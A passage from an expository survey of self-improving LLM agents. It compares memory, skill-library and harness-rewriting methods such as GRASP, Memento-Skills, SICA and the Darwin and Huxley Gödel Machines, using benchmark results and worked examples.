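Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but this is too strong for Mem0, which matched full history on GPT-5.4 in the paper and scored higher on the leaderboard, with wide margins of error on both. The benchmark also suits full histories because each series is short, at most 120 tasks, while an agent that works for months will produce more text than any context can hold. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the 12 original systems. Snorkel AI had tested newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, only on other benchmarks, so how much they gain from their own history is unknown.

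Accumulated experience sometimes made agents worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) over 120 poker hands without memory, but only 115 with a notepad. ACE, which keeps a playbook of general strategies, gained almost nothing on radio signals in any of its five runs, which suggests that the playbook barely affected its answers. Such a playbook may be poorly suited to storing a running list of channels.

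One reason agents failed was that they relied on outdated beliefs. Halfway through the database questions, a simulated migration adds a column of updated electronics prices and leaves the old column in place. An agent that follows its old note can still run its query without an error, but it gets an outdated price. In the experiments, agents often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

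Other agents overreacted to the latest result. After a sales forecast scored 0.945, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. The next score was 0.936, so it predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years instead. Agents also failed to use what they had stored. In the fifteenth survival dataset, an agent had relevant evidence from earlier studies but decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to "a different study schema", and submitted the same estimates for all 28.

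A system can score well on the gain metric by starting badly. The notepad version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest final score of any system on patient survival but the largest gain, because its score without notes was even lower. Asawa and colleagues therefore report the final reward alongside the gain.

### Comparing kinds of stored text on one model

Most memory papers test their method with their own choice of model and benchmark, which makes their gains hard to compare. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) tested six existing methods and their own, RSEA, using the same model for all seven within each benchmark. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for ALFWorld and a 30-billion-parameter one for the other tests. These included the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent handles customer requests, and WebShop, a simulated online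 shop.

ReAct, the baseline, alternates between reasoning and acting and stores no text. GEPA optimises a single prompt, and Agent Workflow Memory extracts step-by-step procedures from successful attempts. RSEA keeps a short strategy, a list of skills and a playbook, and rewrites all three after each round of practice. The table leaves out Reflexion because it retries each task, while the other methods attempt each task once.

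| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | τ-bench success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 70.7% | 0.136 | 36.7% |
| RSEA | 69.3% | 0.437 | 40.0% |
| ACE | 66.9% | 0.453 | 40.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 65.4% | 0.460 | 51.7% |
| ReAct (nothing stored) | 64.6% | 0.429 | 41.7% |
| GEPA | 63.9% | 0.415 | 41.7% |

No kind of stored text was best on all three benchmarks. Dynamic Cheatsheet had the highest score on ALFWorld and the lowest on the other two. On WebShop, its notes lowered the agent's score by more than two-thirds. Agent Workflow Memory led on τ-bench and WebShop, though by small margins. Its ten-point lead over ReAct on τ-bench amounts to six tasks, because the test had only 60. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that stored strategies help most when a weak model lacks the right procedure, and least when the instructions for its tools already contain that procedure.

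A rule can help with some tasks and interfere with others. On ALFWorld, RSEA learned to switch on a desk lamp before examining an object, and success on "examine" tasks rose from 6.7% to 26.7%, but success on "clean" tasks fell from 80% to 73.5%. *RIZZ* (2026) addresses this by keeping separate playbooks for different families of tasks and sending each new task to the one that fits. It also keeps a shared playbook, which a rule enters only after it has helped in several families.

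RSEA guards against harmful notes by testing them. After each rewrite, it runs the agent on separate validation tasks and saves the new text as its best version only if the score beats every earlier one, including the score with no text. On WebShop every rewrite failed this test, so RSEA stored nothing and ran as plain ReAct. The small difference between the RSEA and ReAct scores in the table is therefore noise.

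Without the validation tasks, RSEA scored 100% on the tasks used to write its notes but only 66.7% on the ALFWorld test. With the validation tasks, it scored 67.3% on the test. The validation check therefore exposed severe overfitting but barely changed the ALFWorld test score. It helps more where notes seriously harm performance, as on WebShop, but its guarantee covers only the validation tasks. On τ-bench, RSEA scored slightly below ReAct, though the difference was not statistically significant.

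### How much the feedback tells the agent

Validation tasks require a reliable score, but deployed agents often get much less feedback. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) compared agents given different amounts of feedback after each task. The tasks came from the banking part of τ-bench, where the agent must find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents while talking to a simulated customer. A task succeeds if the final database is correct. The agent worked through 97 tasks four times, and after each conversation it could write a short rule for handling a particular situation.

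The baseline agent could search the policy documents but kept no memory. A second agent learned only whether it had passed or failed. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but could not propose a correct action that it could not check. A third agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. With Mistral Large as the model, the three agents' average success rates were 6.4%, 10.3% and 17.0%, respectively. Of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved, the agent with only pass-or-fail results solved 5 at least once, and the agent with corrections solved 22. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised success from 24.8% to 39.7%.

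When the agent that learned from verdicts solved a task, it solved the same task again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent given corrections. The tasks it solved may have been easier, though, since the baseline could also solve most of them.

The rules also worked for a different model. Mistral Large scored 28.9% with the memory Claude Sonnet 5 had built, well above the 17.0% it scored with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's memory. Tablan and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory holds general rules and not just cached answers. They also note that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise when a rule applies.

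But all these gains came on tasks the memory had already covered. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round it had notes on dozens of other tasks. Its success rate in that round was still statistically indistinguishable from the baseline's. The notes did little for new tasks, and the result is closer to task fitting than to self-improvement by the definition in *SelfImprove-Bench*. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate rules. They ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

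### When an agent scores its own memories

Often nobody tells the agent whether it succeeded, so the agent scores its own work before storing it. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such scores are by having models answer factual questions, grade their own answers and store both. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%. When the harness retrieved memories by score, it tended to reuse the most overrated wrong answers most often.

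Asking a stronger model to check the memories did not solve the problem. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 regraded Claude Haiku's answers, and the largest model's verdicts correlated with the truth at only 0.29. It also tended to err on the same answers that Claude Haiku had overrated. Combining the three judges didn't help either, because when they all agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. A checker that looked up evidence reached a correlation of 0.76, and its errors were almost unrelated to Claude Haiku's.

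A later experiment tested the effect in a working agent on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing SQL. For each question, the harness retrieves the four most similar past attempts and shows the agent the score stored with each. A wrong attempt with a good score can therefore mislead the agent, which may then store another wrong attempt.

A short model describes this loop. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate on a new question is e = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is its error rate when no memories are wrong and κ measures how much the wrong ones add. The agent accepts its own wrong answers with probability ℓ and its right ones with probability s. Among newly trusted memories, the share that are wrong is then

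q = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

The memory settles where q equals p. The measured values on BIRD were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. If wrong memories had no effect on later answers, κ would be 0 and 28% of trusted memories would be wrong. With the measured κ, the model predicts 45%, and the actual share was 42%. So wrong memories did lead to more wrong memories, but their share levelled off. According to the model, they would take over the memory only if κ were much larger.

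Even these unreliable, self-scored memories raised average accuracy slightly, from 52.4% without a memory to 54.0%. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when Asadolahi and colleagues lowered the scores of suspicious attempts, using checks that need no correct answer. The gain over self-scored memories was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other. The checks flagged queries that crashed, timed out, returned nothing, or filtered on a name that wasn't in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied the name from an old attempt. About 90% of the flagged attempts were wrong. None of these checks would catch a query that wrongly counts new customers along with renewals.

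## Building and revising a library of skills

A saved skill is a procedure that the database agent can run, whereas a note only informs its next query. An engineer can test the renewals query on a month whose total is already known. The harness can replace a faulty version but keep it in case the replacement is worse. Skills can also call each other, so a skill that compares two months only has to run the renewals query twice.

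Some skills are written instructions rather than code. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for unfamiliar SQLite databases, which tells the agent to list the tables, inspect their columns and look for the keys that link them before extracting any data. Such instructions resemble a playbook entry, but they cover a whole kind of task, and the harness loads, tests and replaces them as a unit. The only way to test them is to have an agent follow them on real tasks, which takes much more work than running a query.

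### Voyager's library of programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential skill library. Its agent played Minecraft, a video game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and craft better tools. The agent used GPT-4, without updating its weights, to write short programs that controlled the game.

GPT-4 chose a task based on the agent's inventory, surroundings, and earlier successes and failures. It then wrote a program for the task, which the harness ran in the game. The harness added any errors and game messages to the context for the next version. One such message warned that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks. Another GPT-4 call judged whether the agent had completed the task. If so, the harness saved the program in the library. If four versions failed, the agent moved on to a different task.

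The harness indexed each program by an embedding of its description. Whenever GPT-4 wrote new code, its prompt included the five most relevant programs, which it could build on, and an instruction to write general functions that later programs could reuse.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, more than three times as many as the best of three other agents. Those agents were designed for text tasks, and the researchers had to adapt them to the game.

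Wang and colleagues then removed the library and kept the rest of the system. The agent made stone tools about as quickly as before and took 29 rounds instead of 21 to make iron tools. But its discoveries levelled off later in the run, and it never made a diamond tool, which the full agent did in one of three runs. The researchers also gave the agent four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, where it started with an empty inventory. On these tasks, the library mainly saved time. With it, the agent succeeded in all 12 attempts and took 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without it, the agent succeeded in 11 of 12 and took 26 to 36 rounds.

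The programs also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts by itself but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. Other parts of the system mattered too. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items Voyager found by 93%, because many tasks were too hard when attempted out of order. Removing the GPT-4 check for success cut it by 73%, even though that check was sometimes wrong. For example, it could fail to recognise that string in the inventory meant the agent had killed a spider.

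### Following a failure through Memento-Skills

Voyager corrected its programs before saving them. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also revises skills already in the library. Each skill is a folder of instructions, prompts and scripts, and the agent starts with five basic skills, such as web search.

For each question, the agent follows a cycle of reading, acting, reflecting and writing. It reads by selecting a skill from the library with a *router*, a small retrieval model, and can create a skill if none fits. It then acts by having a frozen Gemini 3.1 Flash model follow the skill. A judge compares the result with the correct answer, and if it is wrong, the agent reflects on the cause and writes a change to the library.

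Suppose the database agent worked this way and answered 1,240 when the correct number of March renewals was 1,100. A model call reads the trajectory and the judge's explanation, then selects the skill most responsible for the error. It should choose the renewals query, which counted new customers, not the skill that listed the tables. If it chooses the wrong one, it will change a skill that worked and leave the fault in place.

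If the renewals query has usually succeeded, a model rewrites part of it, perhaps by adding the missing filter for status code 4. If its success rate is below a threshold after enough attempts, the model restructures it or writes a new skill. The harness then generates a test case, runs the changed skill on it and restores the old version if the test fails. The agent then retries the March question and, if the answer is still wrong, repeats the process up to a fixed number of times. The generated test offers limited protection, because a query can pass it and still fail for other months.

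Zhou and colleagues first tested the system on GAIA, a set of practical questions requiring web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Accuracy on 100 training questions rose from 65.1% on the first attempt to 91.6% by the third round. The agent was retrying the same questions with a judge that knew the answers, so this rise resembles Reflexion's. On 65 new questions, the agent scored 66.0%, close to its first-attempt accuracy in training. A version that retrieved skills but never revised them scored 52.3%. It is unclear how much of this 13.7-point difference came from the revised skills, because the agent never used most of them on the test. No test question was similar enough to the ones those skills came from.

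The skills were more useful on Humanity's Last Exam, where the training and test questions covered the same eight subjects. The agent often applied a skill from one biology question to another. It scored 38.7% on 342 new questions, while the version that did not revise its skills scored 17.9%. That gap may overstate the benefit of revision, since the full system had already scored 30.8% in its first pass through the training questions.

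### Testing an edit before keeping it

A rewritten skill may fix the task that prompted the change but break several others. In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) measure both effects before accepting an edit. They worked mainly with MedAgentBench, in which an agent looks up patient data and places orders on a test server for hospital records.

After every 48 practice tasks, a model groups the agent's failures by cause. A label such as "date filter omitted" suggests a fix, unlike "wrong answer". The model then proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing a skill. The library holds at most ten skills.

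The harness tests each proposal on up to 36 earlier practice tasks from outside the current batch. The agent had originally failed half of them and passed the other half. The harness also reruns the current library on these tasks, because the library may have changed since the agent first attempted them. Let F be the number of original failures that the agent now solves with the edit, and R the number of original successes that it now fails. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts for the current library. The harness accepts an edit only if

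(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

Suppose the current library solves 2 of the 18 original failures and fails 1 of the 18 original successes. An edit that solves 6 and fails 1 scores 4, so it can enter the library. An edit that solves 10 and fails 2 scores 7, but the harness rejects it because it breaks one more task than the current library. If several edits qualify, the harness applies the highest-scoring one.

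With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, GRASP raised accuracy on test tasks from 40.6% to 88.8%. The best of five other memory and skill methods reached 67.8%. Moll and colleagues then removed parts of GRASP to see which ones produced the gain.

| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.8% |
| No limit on newly broken tasks | 81.8% |
| Can add skills but not change or remove them | 80.2% |
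| Runs the tests but picks an edit at random | 67.2% |
| Four proposals per batch, all accepted untested | 63.5% |
| One proposal per batch, accepted untested | 40.1% |
| No skills | 40.6% |

When the agent had no alternative proposals to compare, no test and no limit on newly broken tasks, it did no better with its skills than with none. The extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain, because the version that ran the tests but ignored the results scored more than 20 points below the full method. GRASP made 534 model calls per batch, most of them for the tests, while simple memory methods made 145.

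Moll and colleagues also gave the same test to the five other methods. Each improved by 1.6 to 15 points on task types it had practised, but on average they gained nothing on two task types kept out of training. On those two types, GRASP scored 56.3%, compared with 8.7% without skills. The researchers conclude that testing produces general skills only when the library is small and the agent can edit its contents. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the five methods differ from GRASP in other ways. However, on a second version of the benchmark, GRASP added nothing for GPT-4.1, whose most common failure was running out of its eight permitted actions.

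### From practice tasks to new ones

GRASP's results come mostly from one kind of environment, and most skill methods have no such strict test. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) compared six methods on six benchmarks. Five revise their skills or prompts after practice, and the sixth writes a skill once. All six used the same Qwen model, agent and tasks, and the researchers froze each skill before testing it.

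They measured each skill's gain over the same agent with no skill, both on practice tasks and on new tasks of the same kind:

retention = gain on new tasks − gain on practice tasks

A method called EvoSkill raised an agent's score on practice spreadsheet-editing tasks from 42.5% to 60%, a gain of 17.5 points. On new spreadsheets, the score rose from 27.5% to 30%, a gain of 2.5 points. Retention, the second gain minus the first, was therefore −15 points. Comparing 60% directly with 30% would have exaggerated the loss, because the agent scored lower on the new spreadsheets even without a skill.

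In 21 of 36 combinations of method and benchmark, the agent improved on the practice tasks. On new tasks, it kept the whole gain in five of these, part of it in 13 and none in three. In ten of the 36, the agent did worse on new tasks than it did without a skill.

Two edits from a single run show how this can happen. The method, SkillOpt, was revising one document of instructions for writing R programs to analyse biomedical data. In the second round it added general checks for missing files and wrong table sizes, which raised the score by 2.5 points on practice tasks and by 10 on new ones. In the ninth round it took an instruction to create a summary file when a task required one and made it apply to every task. This raised the practice score by 5 points, twice as much as the earlier edit, but lowered the score on new tasks by 5.

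Reading an edit doesn't reliably reveal its effect either. Piao and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it predicted that both of these edits would do harm. Over 45 edits, its predictions correlated with the results at 0.39 on spreadsheets and about zero on the R tasks. The judge did much better when it compared two finished skills for the same benchmark, where its preference matched the test results in 108 of 126 pairs. A judge may therefore help developers choose among finished skills, but they still need to test an edit to find out whether it helps.

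Piao and colleagues' own method, GSO, stores a guide to writing skills rather than the skills themselves. For each new task, the model uses the guide and the task's files to write a skill, follows it and then discards it, so a file name or column from one task can't become a rule for the next. GSO changes the guide only if the change fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks.

| Benchmark | No skill | Range of the six methods | GSO |
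|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 27.5% | 20.0–40.0% | 60.0% |
| Clinical-trial data in R | 58.8% | 52.9–64.7% | 76.5% |
| Bioinformatics in R | 43.5% | 30.4–43.5% | 60.9% |
| Fixing software | 17.5% | 15.0–25.0% | 47.5% |
| Answering clinicians' questions | 23.9% | 28.6–32.4% | 36.7% |
| Scientific visualisation | 58.3% | 54.8–61.4% | 70.0% |

GSO scored highest on new tasks in every benchmark. Unlike the other methods, it also checked its own output and could retry once, so the results don't show how much of its lead comes from the guide. Every method helped with clinicians' questions, even though the test questions came from medical specialties absent from practice. Each test set had only 17 to 40 tasks, so a single task could change a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points.

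If skills fail because they fit a few practice tasks too closely, practising on more varied tasks should help. Belikova and colleagues tested this with AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks for six job roles, such as data scientist and project manager. Five systems started with hand-written skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations, then revised them after practising on either one task or five. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of automated checks the agent passed.

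| System | Practice, one task | New tasks, one task | Practice, five tasks | New tasks, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | +3.6 | −1.4 | +3.7 | +18.0 |
| Codex | −1.7 | +0.4 | −2.5 | +8.3 |
| Memento-Skills | −12.7 | +0.1 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| MemP | +13.9 | +2.5 | +7.3 | 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | +14.9 | −2.7 | −5.7 | −3.9 |

After one practice task, the average change on new tasks was about zero. After five, the average gain was about 5 points, almost entirely from Hermes and Codex. EvoSkill made the largest gain on its single practice task but did worse on new tasks than before. The systems with five tasks also had more practice, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

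A skill can also become too specialised for one job. Project managers in AFTER use PDF files to prepare summaries for executives, while data scientists extract data from them. Revising the agent's PDF skill on one role's tasks raised its score on new tasks from that role by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. Using the skill revised for one role on the other role's tasks lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

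GRASP's libraries had a similar limit, which depended more on the interface than on the subject. With skills learned on MedAgentBench, the agent scored 78.1% on the second version of that benchmark, slightly above the 76.9% it scored with skills learned on the second version itself. A third benchmark, FHIR-AgentBench, also uses hospital records, but its agents call their tools in a different format. There, the MedAgentBench skills led the agent to make malformed calls and lowered its score from 51.5% to 47.2%.

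Moving skills between models often works better. When gpt-oss-120b used a library written by GPT-5.4, its accuracy on task types it had not practised was 77.8%, compared with 56.3% using its own library. On the types it had practised, however, its accuracy was lower with GPT-5.4's library, at 76.0% instead of 88.8%. GPT-5.4 did worse with gpt-oss-120b's library than with its own, but much better than with none.

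Belikova and colleagues found that skills based on attempts by several models scored 73.1% on new tasks, while those based on a single model's attempts scored 36.0% to 59.4%. Attempts by weaker models produced more transferable skills than attempts by stronger ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with GRASP's results, because in GRASP the same model attempted the tasks and wrote the skills, whereas Belikova and colleagues used separate agents to rewrite them. A weak model's failures may be informative when a stronger model interprets them.

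### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

Most researchers report a single run of a self-improving web agent, with the tasks in a fixed order. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the runs and shuffled the tasks. They tested two methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three web-browsing benchmarks with GPT-5-mini. ReasoningBank stores general lessons from both successes and failures, so its contents are closer to notes than to skills. After each task, the researchers gave the memory system the true outcome, success or failure.

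Adding a memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases, across both methods and 12 groups of tasks. On 180 tasks from a software-hosting site, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without a memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Early luck affects what the agent stores and therefore its later attempts, as it did with Sarukkai and colleagues' stored trajectories.

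The order of the tasks made a larger difference. WebArena, the best known of the three benchmarks, tends to begin with easier tasks. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate by 1.5 points from a baseline of 54.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. Agent Workflow Memory scored 54.1% in the usual order and 49.1% in one shuffled order. Users don't sort their requests by difficulty, so the shuffled results are a better guide to how well these methods would work in practice.

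An agent can keep reusing a bad procedure that happened to work early on. In some runs, the map website failed to load a route, and the agent estimated the distance with the Haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance between two points on a globe. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent stored the formula as a useful method and applied it to later travel questions, where it should have used the site's route planner. The earlier the agent stored the formula, the more often it retrieved it.

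ReasoningBank also recommended actions the agent could not take, such as calling a website's programming interface when it only had a browser. Ye and colleagues gave the memory system detailed grading results, records of failed clicks and clearer instructions on what the agent could do. In one shuffled order, this raised the score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the agent with no memory. Telling the agent truthfully whether it succeeded was therefore not enough to keep out harmful lessons.

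Neither method tests a lesson on other tasks before keeping it, so these results may not apply to GRASP, which does. But GRASP's accuracy still varied between runs. With GPT-5.4 on MedAgentBench, it averaged 85.4% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points.

### When a larger library helps

Skills seem to accumulate best when similar tasks recur, the tools stay the same and something outside the model can check the result. Moll and colleagues tested GRASP in four environments outside medicine, with 20 to 60 test tasks in each. It raised success from 23.3% to 51.7% on ALFWorld's household chores and from 20.7% to 41.3% in WebShop's simulated shop, where tasks have a predictable structure. It added 5 percentage points on database questions, only some of which follow recurring patterns, and less than one point on operating-system tasks, which are more open-ended.

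The database agent's monthly renewals question meets all three conditions. A general research assistant gets a different kind of question each time, so it may build a large library and rarely use most of it, as Memento-Skills did on GAIA.

A skill does harm mainly when the harness retrieves it for the wrong task, since an unused skill does little harm if it stays out of the context. Suppose a new skill fits 2% of tasks and raises success on them by 30 percentage points, which adds 0.6 points overall. If the harness also retrieves it for another 5% of tasks, where it lowers success by 15 points, the overall loss of 0.75 points outweighs the gain. Early skills usually cover the most common tasks, so later ones have less to add, but each is still another skill that the harness can retrieve by mistake.

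Choosing a skill is difficult because skills with similar descriptions can do different things. Zhou and colleagues trained their router to predict which skill would work, using examples generated by another model. On 140 artificial requests, it ranked the right skill first 60% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard embedding model and 32% for keyword search. When the agent attempted full tasks, though, it succeeded 80% of the time with the trained router and 79% with the standard one. The difference may have been small because the model could often complete a task with an imperfect skill. Developers can also train the model itself to use a skill library, but then part of any gain comes from changes to its weights.

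The size at which a library becomes harmful depends on how much of it enters the context and whether anyone has tested it. Memento-Skills built 235 skills for Humanity's Last Exam and still benefited, because a router selected from them for each question. GRASP averaged only five skills, or about 5,600 tokens, and put them all in the context. On the same tasks, a simple memory collected more than 330 correction notes, or about 34,500 tokens, and scored 41.2%, barely above the 40.6% scored without notes. Those notes were also untested, so their number may not have been the main problem. Removing or rewriting skills matters even in a small library. When GRASP could only add skills, its score fell by 8.6 points, although every addition had passed the same test.

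## Agents that rewrite the software around the model

A skill library sits inside a harness that people wrote, but an agent that can edit code can also rewrite the harness. Such an edit affects every later task, as the database agent's new query tool does, so a bad edit can do more damage than a bad skill.

Researchers therefore make the edits part of a search. A search program picks one version of the agent and gives its code and records of its failures to an editor, which may be the agent itself or a separate agent. The editor changes the code, and the program runs the new version on a set of benchmark tasks and keeps or discards it based on the results. The cycle then repeats, with the model frozen throughout.

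For the database agent, the records might show that many wrong totals came from tables with duplicate rows. The editor could make the query tool count each customer once, and the program would rerun the agent on fifty questions with known answers. If correct answers rose from 31 to 36, the program would keep the change, though some of the gain might be luck.

### What a harness can add to one model

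ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules an agent must work out by playing, shows how much a harness can matter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two harnesses the organisation uses to test models. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, adapted to each provider's models, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

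OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness, according to ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted that month by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The gap was larger for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% with the adapted harness and 62.7% with the standard one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the cost as $19,000 with the adapted harness and $26,000 with the standard one, so the higher score didn't come from spending more.

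OpenAI had already noticed the effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to settings that retain reasoning and condense the conversation. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

People chose those settings, and the gap partly reflects how badly the standard harness suited these models. A harness helps less when the model can already solve a problem in one stretch of reasoning. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), an agent rewrote itself to do better on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, but improved little. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the starting agent, which could pass problems to o3-mini, averaged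 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude reasoning aids in the harness interrupted the model's own reasoning.

### Choosing which version to edit

Coding tasks gave the same system, known as SICA, more room to improve. In each round, SICA has the best version so far write the next one. "Best" takes account of speed and cost as well as accuracy:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

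Cost and time are measured per problem, and the term for each stops falling once the cost or time reaches its limit. If the agent runs out of time, U is halved. A version that scores 0.5, spends $2 and takes 120 seconds has a U of 0.60. One that scores 0.6 but spends $4 and takes 240 seconds has a U of 0.50, so SICA would rank the less accurate agent higher.

The first version of SICA could change a file only by overwriting all of it. It soon wrote a tool for editing part of a file, and in the ninth round it added one that finds where a program defines a given name. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real issues in Python projects, its score rose from 17% to 53%. The 15 rounds mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost about $7,000.

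The scores rose unevenly, with versions 12, 13 and 14 scoring 44%, 27% and 53%. When many scores vary this much, the highest probably overstates how good that version is. The final score also came from the same 50 tasks that were used in choosing the versions.

A search that always edits the best version may also never try an approach that lowers the score a little at first and raises it later. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, keeps an archive of every version that runs and can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents. A version's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The chosen parent reads its own test logs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code.

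Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, and a search that edited only the top scorer would probably have abandoned them. To save money, the researchers tested each new version on 10 tasks, the promising ones on 50 more, and only the leaders on 200, but one run still took about two weeks.

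The agents it produced had better editing tools, as SICA's did. They also attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt, so part of the gain came from doing more work per task. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was about 24 points on the search tasks and 17 on the full benchmark.

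Much of the improvement carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved only on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.

### Why the best coder may not be the best parent

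SICA and the Darwin machine both assume that versions better at coding will produce better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked this assumption using finished searches. For each version, they found the highest score that any of its descendants reached, then measured how well the score used to select parents had predicted that maximum. Weighted by the number of tests behind each prediction, the correlations were 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin machine on SWE-bench tasks, and 0.27 and 0.38 on Polyglot. A version's own score therefore only weakly predicts how well its best descendant will do.

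Their alternative is to judge a version by its whole family. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a *clade*, and the Huxley machine pools the test results of every version in the clade:

family score = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose version A passes 30 of 50 tests, and its two children pass 20 and 25. Version B passes 25, and its children pass 30 and 32. A is the better coder, but B has the higher family score, which is the share of tests passed by a version and its children together: 87/150, or 0.58, against 75/150, or 0.50, for A. The search is therefore more likely to edit B again. The choice is partly random, more so for families with few test results and less so as the budget runs out.

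The family score's weighted correlations with the best descendant's result were 0.78 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. The researchers left the branch containing the best descendant out of the score so that its result wouldn't be used to predict itself. Without the weighting, the family score's lead on SWE-bench was much smaller, at 0.51 against SICA's 0.44.

Pooling results also lets the search run fewer tests on each version. SICA and the Darwin machine test every new version on a batch of tasks right away, even if it fails the early ones. The Huxley machine runs one task at a time, then either tests an existing version again or creates a new one. It creates a new one only while the number of versions is no greater than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 versions, with an average of 14 or 15 tests each.

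Wang and colleagues compared the three systems by giving each the same starting agent, the same models and a limit of 800 tests. CPU-hours here are the processor time set aside for each run.

| System | SWE-bench subset, from 40.0% | CPU-hours | Polyglot, from 20.3% | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
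| Huxley machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The SWE-bench subset had 60 tasks, so the Huxley machine's lead over the Darwin machine was two tasks. The time savings are clearer, but they come only partly from choosing better parents. The Huxley machine also starts a new job whenever a processor is free, and a search with a different selection rule could do the same.

A longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On unfamiliar tasks from the related SWE-bench Lite, the evolved agent scored 40.1% and the starting agent 34.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. The evolved agent scored 48.8% on those tasks when it used the larger GPT-5. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the harness works across models, but they give no score for the starting agent with GPT-5, so the improvement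 could come from the model alone. The Darwin machine's before-and-after test is better evidence of transfer between models.

### AIDE²: eight days against two years

The company Weco AI applied the method to a research agent, whose job is to improve other programs. Weco first described the system, AIDE², in July 2026, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. An inner agent tries to improve the code for a task within a fixed dollar budget, and an outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The tasks cover training machine-learning models, designing algorithms for hard optimisation problems and improving other agents' harnesses.

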